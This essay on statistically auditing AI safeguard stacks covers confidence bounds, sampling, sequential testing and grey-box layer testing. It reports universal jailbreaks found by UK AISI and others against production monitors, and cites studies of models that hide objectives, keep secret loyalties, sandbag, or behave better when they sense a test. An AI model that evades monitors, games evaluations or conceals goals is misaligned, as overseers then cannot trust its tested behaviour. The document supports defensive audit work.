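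Drug trials have long had the same problem, because they may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that the drug may still cause them. The exact formula also works at other confidence levels, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives this as the reason to prefer it to the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the auditor replaces 0.05 with 0.01 and needs 459 clean answers to support "under 1%".

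### When some of the answers fail

The same reasoning works when *k* of the *n* answers fail. The upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from *i* = 0 to *k*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* answers fail. The lower bound is the rate at which *k* or more failures would happen only 5% of the time. Statisticians call the range between the two an exact binomial interval, or a Clopper–Pearson interval, and any statistics package will compute it. For 300 queries, the results are:

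| Failures in 300 | Observed rate | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound | "Under 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.99% | Supported |
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.02% | 1.57% | Undecided |
| 3 | 1.00% | 0.27% | 2.56% | Undecided |
| 7 | 2.33% | 1.10% | 4.34% | Refuted |

Each bound here has its own 5% risk of error. Many statistical packages instead split the 5% between the two ends of the interval by default, which makes the interval wider. For no failures in 300, such a package gives an upper bound of 1.22%, and Claim A would seem to lack support. The plan should specify which convention applies, or the parties may argue about it once they know the result.

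One to six failures leave the claim undecided, which is a likely outcome even when the claim is accurate. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, half of what the company promises, the chance of the 300 clean answers needed for confirmation is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. Using all 1,000 queries on Claim A would allow up to four failures but raise the chance of confirmation to only 44%. At a true rate of 0.1%, 300 queries would confirm the claim about 74% of the time. A company that wants confirmation from a small sample should therefore promise a failure rate well above the one it expects.

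Exact intervals also give little information about how far above zero a rare failure rate is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to harmful outputs and finds that the lower bound is often zero, because only a very large sample is likely to contain a rare failure.

### Repeats, unrepresentative prompts and grading errors

The formulas hold only if each query is an independent draw. Repeating a prompt therefore gives less evidence than sending a new one, even though language models answer with some randomness. Suppose the invented auditor sends 60 prompts five times each and gets 300 clean answers. If the system always treats a given prompt the same way, the auditor has only 60 pieces of evidence and a bound of 4.9%. In practice, the repeats add some information. For *n* total answers, with *m* repeats per prompt and a correlation ρ between answers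 to the same prompt, the effective sample size is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 300 answers to about 100, with a bound near 3%.

*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how randomness affects jailbreaks, makes this mistake. It runs 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and computes its confidence intervals as if it had 5,000 independent trials. Those intervals are adequate for the success rate on the 1,000 prompts tested, but for new prompts they are too narrow by a factor of up to about 2.2. Resampling whole groups of answers avoids this error. However, *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, points out that if every group has the same result, the computed interval shrinks to a single point, which does not show that the uncertainty is zero.

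The sample also has to come from the population that the claim covers. If the auditor writes all 300 requests, the bound applies only to the kind of request that auditor tends to write. The auditor can do better by building a much larger pool from the written definition of the class, using several authors and sources, and selecting 300 requests with a random number generator. Even then, the result applies only to the pool. Real attackers choose requests they expect to work, so their success rate may be far higher.

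Grading errors can matter more than either problem. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models and graded the answers in several ways. Attacks written in less widely used languages had an average success rate of 96.0% when a keyword search graded the answers and 2.7% when a language model with detailed scoring instructions did. Keyword graders usually look for stock refusal phrases, so they may well count a useless answer in another language as a successful attack.

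Missed violations are more dangerous for an auditor than false alarms. If the grader recognises only 90% of violating answers, 300 answers that all pass support a bound of about 1.1%, which is too high to confirm Claim A. The auditor would need 332 passing answers to confirm it. Having experts recheck every flagged answer reduces false alarms but doesn't find the violations that the grader missed. Experts should therefore also read the answers that the grader passed, or a random sample large enough to estimate how many violations it misses.

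### Dividing the sample into strata

A simple random sample may by chance contain very few requests of some important kind. Stratified sampling prevents this. The auditor divides the population into groups (strata), decides how many queries each group gets, and samples at random within each group. The estimated failure rate for the whole population is the sum of the group failure rates, each weighted by the group's share of the population.

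In the invented auditor's pool, 40% of the requests ask for malware, 30% for exploit chains, 20% for large-scale scanning and 10% for help with stealing credentials. A simple random sample of 300 might contain anywhere from 20 to 40 requests about credentials. A stratified sample with the same proportions as the pool contains 120, 90, 60 and 30 requests from the four groups. Differences between the groups then add no random error to the overall estimate, and the zero-failure bound for the whole class still holds.

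Stratifying also shows how little the auditor knows about each group. If all 300 answers are clean, the proportional split gives an upper bound of 2.5% for malware but 9.5% for credentials. An equal split of 75 queries each would bring every group's bound to 3.9%, but the overall bound would rise to about 1.6%, because malware, the largest group, would get too few queries. The auditor has to choose between a tighter bound for the whole class and more even bounds across the groups. Claim A covers the whole class, so the proportional split is the right one here.

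Average accuracy can hide large differences between categories. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that extracts patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy on the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%.

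### Sampling and searching

To estimate a failure rate, the auditor fixes a random sample of queries in advance and sends all of them. Red-teaming is a search for a failure, so the auditor instead uses each answer to choose the most promising next query.

Suppose the auditor notices that requests disguised as homework sometimes get past the system's safeguards, writes 20 variations, and sees 15 succeed. The resulting 75% doesn't measure the system's failure rate, because the auditor chose those 20 requests for their chance of success.

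When Zhou and colleagues planted weaknesses of different sizes in a simulated question-answering system, adaptive search strategies found them far more often than sampling evenly across known groups did. Sampling evenly often led to a formal pass that was correct for that test, but a reader could easily mistake it for proof that the system was robust. An ideal auditor who already knew the weakness's location needed only about 15 to 25 queries.

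The result of a search is hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that tests of safeguards use the strongest credible attack under a defined budget, and that reports give the attempts, tokens, time and cost. It cites UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5, in which expert testers used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build software that inserted a jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns. The jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test with plain prompts would have missed how severe the attack becomes when automated. OpenAI also warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a problem, which is a fair concern if the claim is about attackers with little skill and time.

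When an auditor estimates the success rate of an adaptive attack, each complete attack counts as one trial, as *Cortex* specifies. If an attack takes 20 queries, a budget of 1,000 queries allows 50 trials. If none of the 50 succeeds, the upper bound on the success rate is about 6%.

When a search turns up dozens of suspected weaknesses, some will be flukes. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) addresses this by controlling the expected share of reported findings that are false. For a few serious findings, it is simpler to send fresh versions of each request and have experts grade the new answers.

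Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, show that a claim that a system never leaks a secret is much easier to refute than to prove. One recorded leak refutes it, and anyone can check the leak by replaying it. To prove the claim, the auditor has to test every permitted prompt or find a sound argument from the system's structure, which is computationally intractable in general.

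They also measured how often random samples miss leaks. They trained fictitious secrets into open-weight models, trained the models to refuse requests for them, and wrote 4,096 prompts for each secret, few enough to test them all. Of 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. A random sample of 256 prompts would miss every leak in about 41% of those 30 cases, mostly because many of them leaked on only a handful of prompts. If a secret leaked on just one prompt, an auditor would need to send 3,892 of the 4,096 for a 95% chance of finding it. If none of 256 random prompts leaked the secret, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still leak it, at 95% confidence.

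Searching was not a reliable substitute for the complete test. In a separate comparison, an automated search of 256 queries failed to extract 15 secrets, 10 of which leaked in the complete test. The search also used prompts of a different kind to extract one secret that had not leaked in the complete test. These were small experiments on planted secrets, and a public AI system accepts far more than 4,096 prompts, so the difficulty is greater in practice. A single failure does not decide Claim A, though, because a system can fail on a known request and still fail on fewer than 1% of requests.

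### Checking the results before the end

An auditor whose queries are expensive would like to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Looking at the results early causes errors if the auditor uses them to decide when to stop, but is harmless if the auditor always sends the full sample.

Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1%, so Claim A is narrowly false. An auditor who commits to 299 queries, and confirms the claim only if all are clean, will wrongly confirm it just under 5% of the time. An auditor who instead recalculates the ordinary upper bound after every query, and confirms the claim as soon as the bound falls below 1%, could do so after 299 queries with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, 773 with three or 913 with four. Each opportunity adds to the risk, and by the 1,000th query this auditor will have wrongly confirmed the claim about 12% of the time. Zhou and colleagues note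 that anyone who checks an ordinary significance test continuously, with no limit on the data, is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Anytime-valid methods control the error rate however often the auditor checks the results. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains them in terms of betting. The auditor bets against the hypothesis it hopes to reject, in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against the hypothesis. The running total of the winnings is called an e-process.

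For Claim A, the auditor could start with 1 unit of money and bet against the hypothesis that at least 1% of requests get through. Each clean answer multiplies its money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average, and at higher rates it loses money on average. If the true rate is at least 1%, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check after every query and confirm the claim as soon as it has 20 units.

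That takes 373 clean answers in a row, and each failure adds about 200 more. With no failures, this is 74 more queries than the fixed plan needs, but the auditor can continue after a failure. The fixed plan of 299 clean answers is an extreme case of the same game, in which the auditor bets everything on having no failures. Each clean answer multiplies the auditor's money by 1/0.99, which brings it just past 20 after 299 queries, and a single failure leaves the auditor with nothing.

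Early stopping has a stricter limit in a search. Zhou and colleagues prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully declare, before the agreed search budget runs out, that a search strategy will fail to find a weakness, because the next query might succeed. The auditor can stop early after finding enough evidence of a weakness, but has to use the whole budget before reporting a pass.

In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues argue that AI evaluation should generally adopt sequential testing, because fixed-size benchmarks are too large for some purposes and too small for others. UK AISI has released optstop, a free tool that stops an evaluation early, which Pilditch (2026) describes in *Knowing When to Stop*. The tool estimates performance on each test item and each group of items, using a statistical model that allows for repeats of the same item. It stops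 when the interval around an estimate narrows to a target width, 5 percentage points by default, or when more data no longer narrow it. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so it samples for longer.

In nine test settings, each with about 200 items repeated 10 times, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The estimates differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. Errors of this size are acceptable for a capability score near 50%, but for Claim A, an error of 2.2 points would be more than twice the rate the company promises.

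Pilditch acknowledges a more basic limit. The tool guarantees the width of the interval but not its accuracy. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and they are least reliable near 0% and 100%. The nine main tests didn't trigger the extra caution below 1%, because the lowest score was about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately. He also relies on the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on the reason for stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* notes that a similar belief about Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, holds only under specific conditions.

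An auditor could still use optstop to avoid wasting queries on repeats, or for claims with thresholds far from zero. AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends trying it first on completed data, or in a "shadow mode" that runs the full evaluation and reports what the tool would have saved. The items must be in random order, and a change to the system during the run can invalidate the decision to stop. A fixed sample or an e-process is safer for a claim of "under 1%".

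### How long testers have had

Time can limit an audit more than the number of queries allowed. Most published testing periods come from evaluations before a model's release, when the launch date sets the deadline. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists these periods from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did most of the research for the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

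| Model and release | Tester | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

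Apollo Research also had early access to Claude Opus 4.6, but declined to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, which is longer than any of the periods in the table.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports the longest continuous access each company had given an outside tester before release: two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. Some of these figures come from the companies' own survey answers. Google DeepMind and xAI limited testers' queries, for example by requests per minute or tokens per day, but set the limits higher than for the public. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported no limits on the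 number or rate of queries.

An audit of a deployed system should finish before the company changes the configuration. Grading takes much of the time. If two experts each need five minutes per answer, the 500 answers for Claims A and B will take each of them about 42 hours, which is more than a working week. Writing the requests, waiting for approval and settling disagreements will take additional time.

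### Dividing the invented audit's 1,000 queries

The invented auditor divides its budget before it sends anything:

| Purpose | Queries | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Claim A: under 1% of prohibited requests get through | 300 | 299 clean answers are enough, with one to spare |
| Claim B: the monitor catches at least 90% of violating answers | 200 | Up to 12 misses in 200 violating answers would still support the claim |
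| Claim C: the audit endpoint runs the public configuration | 400 | The auditor has to query both endpoints to compare them |
| Reserve | 100 | Repeats of doubtful results, or a retest after a repair |

The split for Claim B works only if all 200 queries produce violating answers, so the auditor plans to use the helpful-only model for them. The auditor sets aside no queries for an open-ended search, because none of the three claims is that the safeguards never fail. If the company had claimed that, the auditor would have used a large part of the query budget to look for a failure.

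For Claim A, the auditor draws 300 requests from its pool in proportion to the four groups and sends each once from an ordinary account. One request times out. The plan excludes timeouts and doesn't replace them, so 299 answers remain. Two experts grade every answer and find no violation. The upper bound is 0.997%, so the auditor can report that the result supports "under 1%" at 95% confidence, for requests from this pool, on the named configuration and date. This assumes the experts missed nothing and the company hasn't tampered with the answers. It also depends on Claim C, since the auditor has so far tested only the audit endpoint.

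Suppose that the company changes its output monitor a week later to repair a weakness that the auditor found while testing Claim B. The 299 clean answers came from a configuration that no longer runs. The auditor uses its reserve to send 100 new requests, and all the answers are clean. The upper bound is 2.95%, so the retest supports only a claim of "under 3%". The repaired system may well be better than the old one, but the auditor can't show that it meets the original standard with the queries it has left.

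Changing a classifier can create new gaps while closing old ones, and only evidence about the new version can rule that out. The old and new results therefore shouldn't be combined into 399 clean answers with a bound of 0.75%, even if the company argues that the repair only made the monitor stricter. The auditor could take the missing 199 queries from Claim C, if it hasn't used them yet, but it would then know less about whether the public gets the repaired system at all. The easier solution is a clause in the original contract that gives the auditor another 300 queries whenever the configuration changes during the audit.

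## Grey-box testing of the safeguards layer by layer

The hypothetical auditor's 299 clean answers support Claim A, but they don't show whether the model refused the requests or the output monitor blocked its answers. If the monitor provides most of the protection, an attacker who evades it can defeat the whole stack. Claim B covers the monitor alone, and the auditor needs grey-box access to test that claim.

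### The procedure

The auditor starts by getting the design of the safeguard stack: the order of the layers, what each one reads (the user's prompt, the model's answer or the whole conversation), its threshold, and what the product does when the layer flags something. The auditor also needs the exact policy that the filters enforce, or it may count an answer that the policy allows as a miss. In 2025, Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, and a detailed content policy with specific prohibited requests and grading criteria. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that the documents helped the two organizations choose where to look.

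The auditor then tests each layer with the others off. To test the refusal training, it turns off the filters and sends prohibited requests to the same model that the public uses. To test the output monitor, it uses violating answers from a helpful-only model. Account enforcement has to be off for these tests too.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes results for one layer, the model without its filters. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, refused 91.5% of the requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The filters would have to deal with the remaining 8.5% and 41%, respectively. But GPT-5.6 Sol looks much safer on other requests. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives it a safety score of 0.983 on a test named "Production Chat", also without filters. A layer's miss rate depends on the population of requests,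 just as the whole stack's does, so the auditor should test every layer on the same requests before combining the results.

An observation-only mode makes this easier. Each filter records its decision but blocks nothing, so a single answer produces a decision from every filter, and the auditor can see how often the filters miss the same harmful exchanges. OpenAI ran one of its tests of Astra's behaviour with the safeguards in this mode. The mode doesn't work for the refusal training, because a refusal gives the output monitor no harmful answer to classify. To compare those two layers, the auditor has to send the same request to both the public model and the helpful-only model.

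When a violating answer gets through, the auditor reads each layer's decision to find out why. The topical classifier may not have passed the answer on to the reasoning monitor. The monitor may have read it and put it in a permitted category. Or the monitor may have flagged it correctly, but the product's software failed to block it. These failures look the same from outside, but the company would repair them in different ways. The auditor can confirm the diagnosis by changing one layer at a time and repeating the request several times for each change, because the model's answers vary.

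In the last step, the auditor sends fresh requests through the whole stack from an ordinary account, with every layer and account enforcement on. The auditor may have to repeat this in more than one product, since the software around a model can affect what the filters receive. OpenAI checked this for Astra by comparing its coding tool, Codex, with its always-on agents, called dots. The safeguards blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in both. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 85% in Codex and 87.5% in dots.

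### UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for the user, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI had:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released;
- helpful-only versions of the models;
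- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the safety monitors' chain of thought, meaning the reasoning they write before deciding;
- configurations with particular safeguards turned off, so that the team could test separate components.

OpenAI also turned off the system that bans accounts. The UK AISI team, which included specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity, looked for universal jailbreaks. They tested everything from single responses to the finished product. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to earlier results.

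UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's software, some to correct how its systems enforced the policy, and some to train its classifiers further. UK AISI also found a set of universal jailbreaks against the monitors, using manual and automated attacks. OpenAI used this set both to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement, so a better score on it shows that the monitors resist the known attacks but is weak evidence that they resist new ones.

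The end-to-end tests found faults that tests of single layers would probably have missed. OpenAI had configured the product in a way that let prohibited content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Even a monitor with perfect recall in a separate test can't catch content that the product never sends it.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent that July also shows why the whole system needs testing. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It later built an attack that used both flaws and worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. An auditor who examined each flaw separately might have dismissed both.

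OpenAI reports that by the end of the biological tests, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Developing a universal attack on the full moderation system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its usage monitoring would probably notice an attacker doing this and eventually ban them. This is plausible, but bans were turned off during the tests, so the tests did not check it. OpenAI also doesn't say what share of prohibited requests got through in May or in August, so readers can't tell how much the safeguards improved. UK AISI's own short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirms the access but gives no findings.

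The same two institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters against jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers had prototypes, live classifier scores and a range of configurations from unprotected to fully safeguarded. They were in daily contact with Anthropic during critical phases. They found weaknesses before and after deployment. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for that attack would not have stopped similar ones.

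### Comparable tests in 2026

The cyber safeguards that UK AISI tested in 2026 held up less well. A universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, and a configuration problem kept UK AISI from verifying the final safeguards.

When testing GPT-5.6, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and could see the classifiers' labels in real time. It found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing, often within hours. These jailbreaks appeared not to reduce the model's hacking ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card describes the company's work to reproduce and mitigate them, but also reports that UK AISI expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

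Four private red-teaming firms tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, and could also see the monitor's reasoning and the classifier labels. OpenAI mitigated everything they found before launch. This doesn't contradict UK AISI's expectation, because a company can fix every known attack while the system remains open to attacks nobody has found yet.

OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks shows the effect of each layer more clearly. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. The refusal training therefore stopped almost nothing, and the jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill. In OpenAI's initial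 red-teaming campaign, the safeguards brought the attack's success rate down to 10.0%, and further mitigations reduced it to 0%. The filters provided nearly all the protection, but the 0% result applies only to this attack.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a capability evaluation with the biological content filters off, like the one for GPT-5.5. An auditor can use such results to judge how much harm might be possible if a filter fails, but not how often filters fail.

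### Combining the results for separate layers

Suppose a stack has three layers, and each misses 10% of the violating cases it receives. If the layers fail independently, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

In practice, the auditor has only an estimate of each layer's miss rate. If the auditor tests each layer with 200 queries and finds 20 misses in each, the upper bound on each miss rate is about 15%. This bound comes from a two-sided interval, which is wider and therefore prudent, because all three bounds have to hold at once. Multiplying the three bounds gives 0.15³, or about 0.34%.

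An end-to-end test would need about 880 clean answers to support the same bound. Even if the stack lets through only 0.1%, the chance that all 880 answers are clean is 0.999⁸⁸⁰, or about 41%. The three layer tests take 600 queries in total and can tolerate some misses, so they seem the better choice.

But multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently. If each later layer misses half of the cases that got past the earlier ones, the share that gets through all three is 10% × 50% × 50%, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected under independence. Testing each layer separately could give the same results in both situations. For example, the second layer can miss half of what the first one missed and still miss only 10% overall if it catches about 94% of the rest.

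The auditor therefore has to measure the correlation on the whole stack, by sending the same requests through all the layers. Detecting strong correlation takes fewer than 880 queries. If the stack's true failure rate is 2.5%, 119 end-to-end requests have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

OpenAI's figures for the GPT-5.6 monitoring system suggest that correlation is a real problem. The system checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and OpenAI reports the recall of each check and of the two combined. The table converts these figures into miss rates.

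| Domain | Prompt check | Answer check | Both, if independent | Both, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

The last column assumes that OpenAI counts a case as caught overall when either check flags it. On that assumption, about four times as many cases got past both checks as we would expect if the checks missed cases independently. In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the answer check raised recall only from 79.8% to 80.6%.

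OpenAI chose difficult cases for this evaluation, and cases that are hard for one check are often hard for the other, so the correlation may be weaker in ordinary traffic. Attackers look for difficult cases too, though. OpenAI also trains the model's biological refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This is sensible, but the recall figures can't show whether it works, because both checks belong to the monitoring system.

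### The result for Claim B

The contract defines the monitor in Claim B as the topical classifier and the reasoning monitor together. The auditor sends 200 requests to the helpful-only model, with the filters in observation-only mode, and two experts confirm that all 200 answers violate the policy. The monitor catches 190 of them, or 95%.

The exact interval, again of the wider type, runs from about 91% to 97.6%. Its lower end is above the promised 90%, so the result supports Claim B for requests from this pool on the named configuration and date.

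The logs also show where the monitor is weak:

| Type of request | Violating answers | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 80 | 1 |
| Exploit chains | 60 | 1 |
| Large-scale scanning | 40 | 7 |
| Stealing credentials | 20 | 1 |

The monitor caught only 82.5% of the answers about large-scale scanning. It missed seven, six of them because the topical classifier did not pass them on to the reasoning monitor. The auditor has those six stored answers run through the reasoning monitor directly, which the contract does not count as new queries, and the reasoning monitor catches them all. The company now knows that it needs to repair the classifier. The auditor should report this weakness even though Claim B holds overall, because the monitor's good record on malware does not stop an attacker who wants help with scanning.

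Using the helpful-only model may inflate the measured catch rate, because it may write plainer violations than the public model does, and these may be easier to catch. The logs from the test of Claim A provide a small check. The public model wrote violating answers to 12 of the 299 requests, and the monitor blocked all 12. This is consistent with a catch rate of 95%, but it supports a lower bound of only about 78%.

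These logs also explain the result for Claim A. The model complied with about 4% of the prohibited requests, and the monitor missed about 5% of violating answers in the separate test. If these failures are independent, about 0.2% of requests would get through. The 299 clean answers are consistent with that rate, or any other up to about 1%.

### How much more deeper access finds

In 2024, when outside auditors of leading models had mostly black-box access, Casper and colleagues listed the techniques that each level of access allows. With black-box access, an auditor can run test sets, write attacks by hand and use automated attacks that need only the model's outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the model's internal calculations to find inputs that cause failures, study how the model represents information, and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. The list is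 a good guide to what an auditor could try, but it doesn't measure how many more problems an auditor would find with deeper access.

Later experiments have tried to measure this using models with a planted fault. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, four teams examined a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the one with only API access did not. This suggests that the additional access helped, but one team's failure is weak evidence about black-box access in general.

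*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested several models trained to secretly serve the interests of a particular party, the principal. Five black-box techniques detected the loyalty 0% of the time, even when the auditors knew what condition activated it. Petri, an automated auditing tool, could not reliably tell the trained models from ordinary ones. The audits failed as long as the auditors did not know who the principal was. Each combination of technique and model had only 30 answers, so a zero in any one of them is compatible with a detection rate of up to 9.5%, but every combination produced a zero. Auditors of safeguards therefore have reason to get the design documents and policies as well as access to the model, because knowing what to look for may matter more than sending more queries.

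*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives reasons to be careful with such results. The researchers tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform, using ten models and one team of auditors. They warn that a game this small can't provide reliable detection rates. They also explored several promising techniques only after the game had ended, when they already knew which models were underperforming.

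Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its argument for such access on a newer problem, evaluation awareness. Some models recognise that they are being tested and behave better. When researchers removed speculation about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment can't be run with black-box access because it involves editing the model's reasoning. Even auditors who can read the reasoning can miss evaluation awareness. Anthropic found signs of it in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model in 6.5% of cases, but the model mentioned it in only 0.8%.

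Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get the same access as a company's own evaluators unless the company can show they don't need it. Apollo Research does such evaluations itself, so it would benefit from this change. Its evidence is also about deception and loss of control, while the invented audit is about prohibited requests. Still, the model in that audit might refuse more often when a request looks like a test, which would make Claim A look better supported than it is. The filter logs would not reveal this. Auditors need less access to check Claim B than Apollo Research asks for.

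### Whether grey-box failures overstate the danger

OpenAI points out that UK AISI's tests were unlike a real attack. Criminals can't read the monitor's reasoning, don't have the design documents, and risk a ban with each flagged request, so some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for them to discover. This is a fair objection to reading "six hours" as the time a criminal would need.

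This objection casts less doubt on the failure itself, because a finished jailbreak can work for someone who had no part in developing it. The auditor can check this by replaying the attack from an ordinary account with all the safeguards active, including bans. If the attack still works, grey-box testing has overstated only how easy it was to find.

The auditor can also estimate how much harder the bans would make an attack. Suppose that in the invented audit, developing an attack sets off 400 flags and the company bans an account after 20 flags. An attacker would need about 20 accounts to develop the same attack, which might discourage an individual but probably not an organised group. Someone who buys the finished attack might need only one account. The audit opinion should therefore report the hours, the access, the number of flags and the result of the replay together.

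After two years of testing, UK AISI found that safeguards were improving but every system it tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. UK AISI's testers are experts, and some have had privileged access, so the finding is better evidence that bypasses exist than that ordinary criminals can find them. To measure how much access matters, an auditor could give two equally skilled teams the same number of hours, one with grey-box access and the other with ordinary accounts that can be banned. Even then, a public system may face many more attackers than the test includes, and they can keep trying for months.

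## Checking that the tested system is the one the public uses

In April 2026, UK AISI defeated the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 with its six-hour universal jailbreak. OpenAI then updated the safeguard stack several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration issue. UK AISI therefore could not confirm that the released version was any stronger than the one it had defeated. The system card gives no details of the issue.

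OpenAI said that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its external campaigns. Those campaigns were separate from UK AISI's test, so the statement doesn't cover UK AISI's jailbreak or contradict its result. It suggests that the updates fixed the weaknesses other testers had already found. UK AISI had broken the earlier safeguards but couldn't complete a valid test of the final ones, and that incomplete check isn't evidence that the final safeguards failed.

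The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the configuration issue was in the deployed version, which would mean that the public had the faulty system. OpenAI, the better source, suggests that the issue was in the version it gave UK AISI. UK AISI may have finished the check privately since then, but no post title on its blog up to late October 2026 mentions a completed check.

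### How the two systems come apart

An audit endpoint may serve an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training ended. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the deployed model, and plans to rerun its evaluations on the deployed one. In an audit of a public system, the tested model can differ from the public one in the same way if engineers set up the audit endpoint before launch and forget to update it.

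Two endpoints with identical weights can still have different system prompts or filter thresholds. In 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt on three occasions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An auditor who used a separate API connection would probably have missed all three.

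Routing can send some users to a different system from the one the auditor reaches. This can be deliberate, as when OpenAI reroutes high-risk cyber traffic to an older model, or accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

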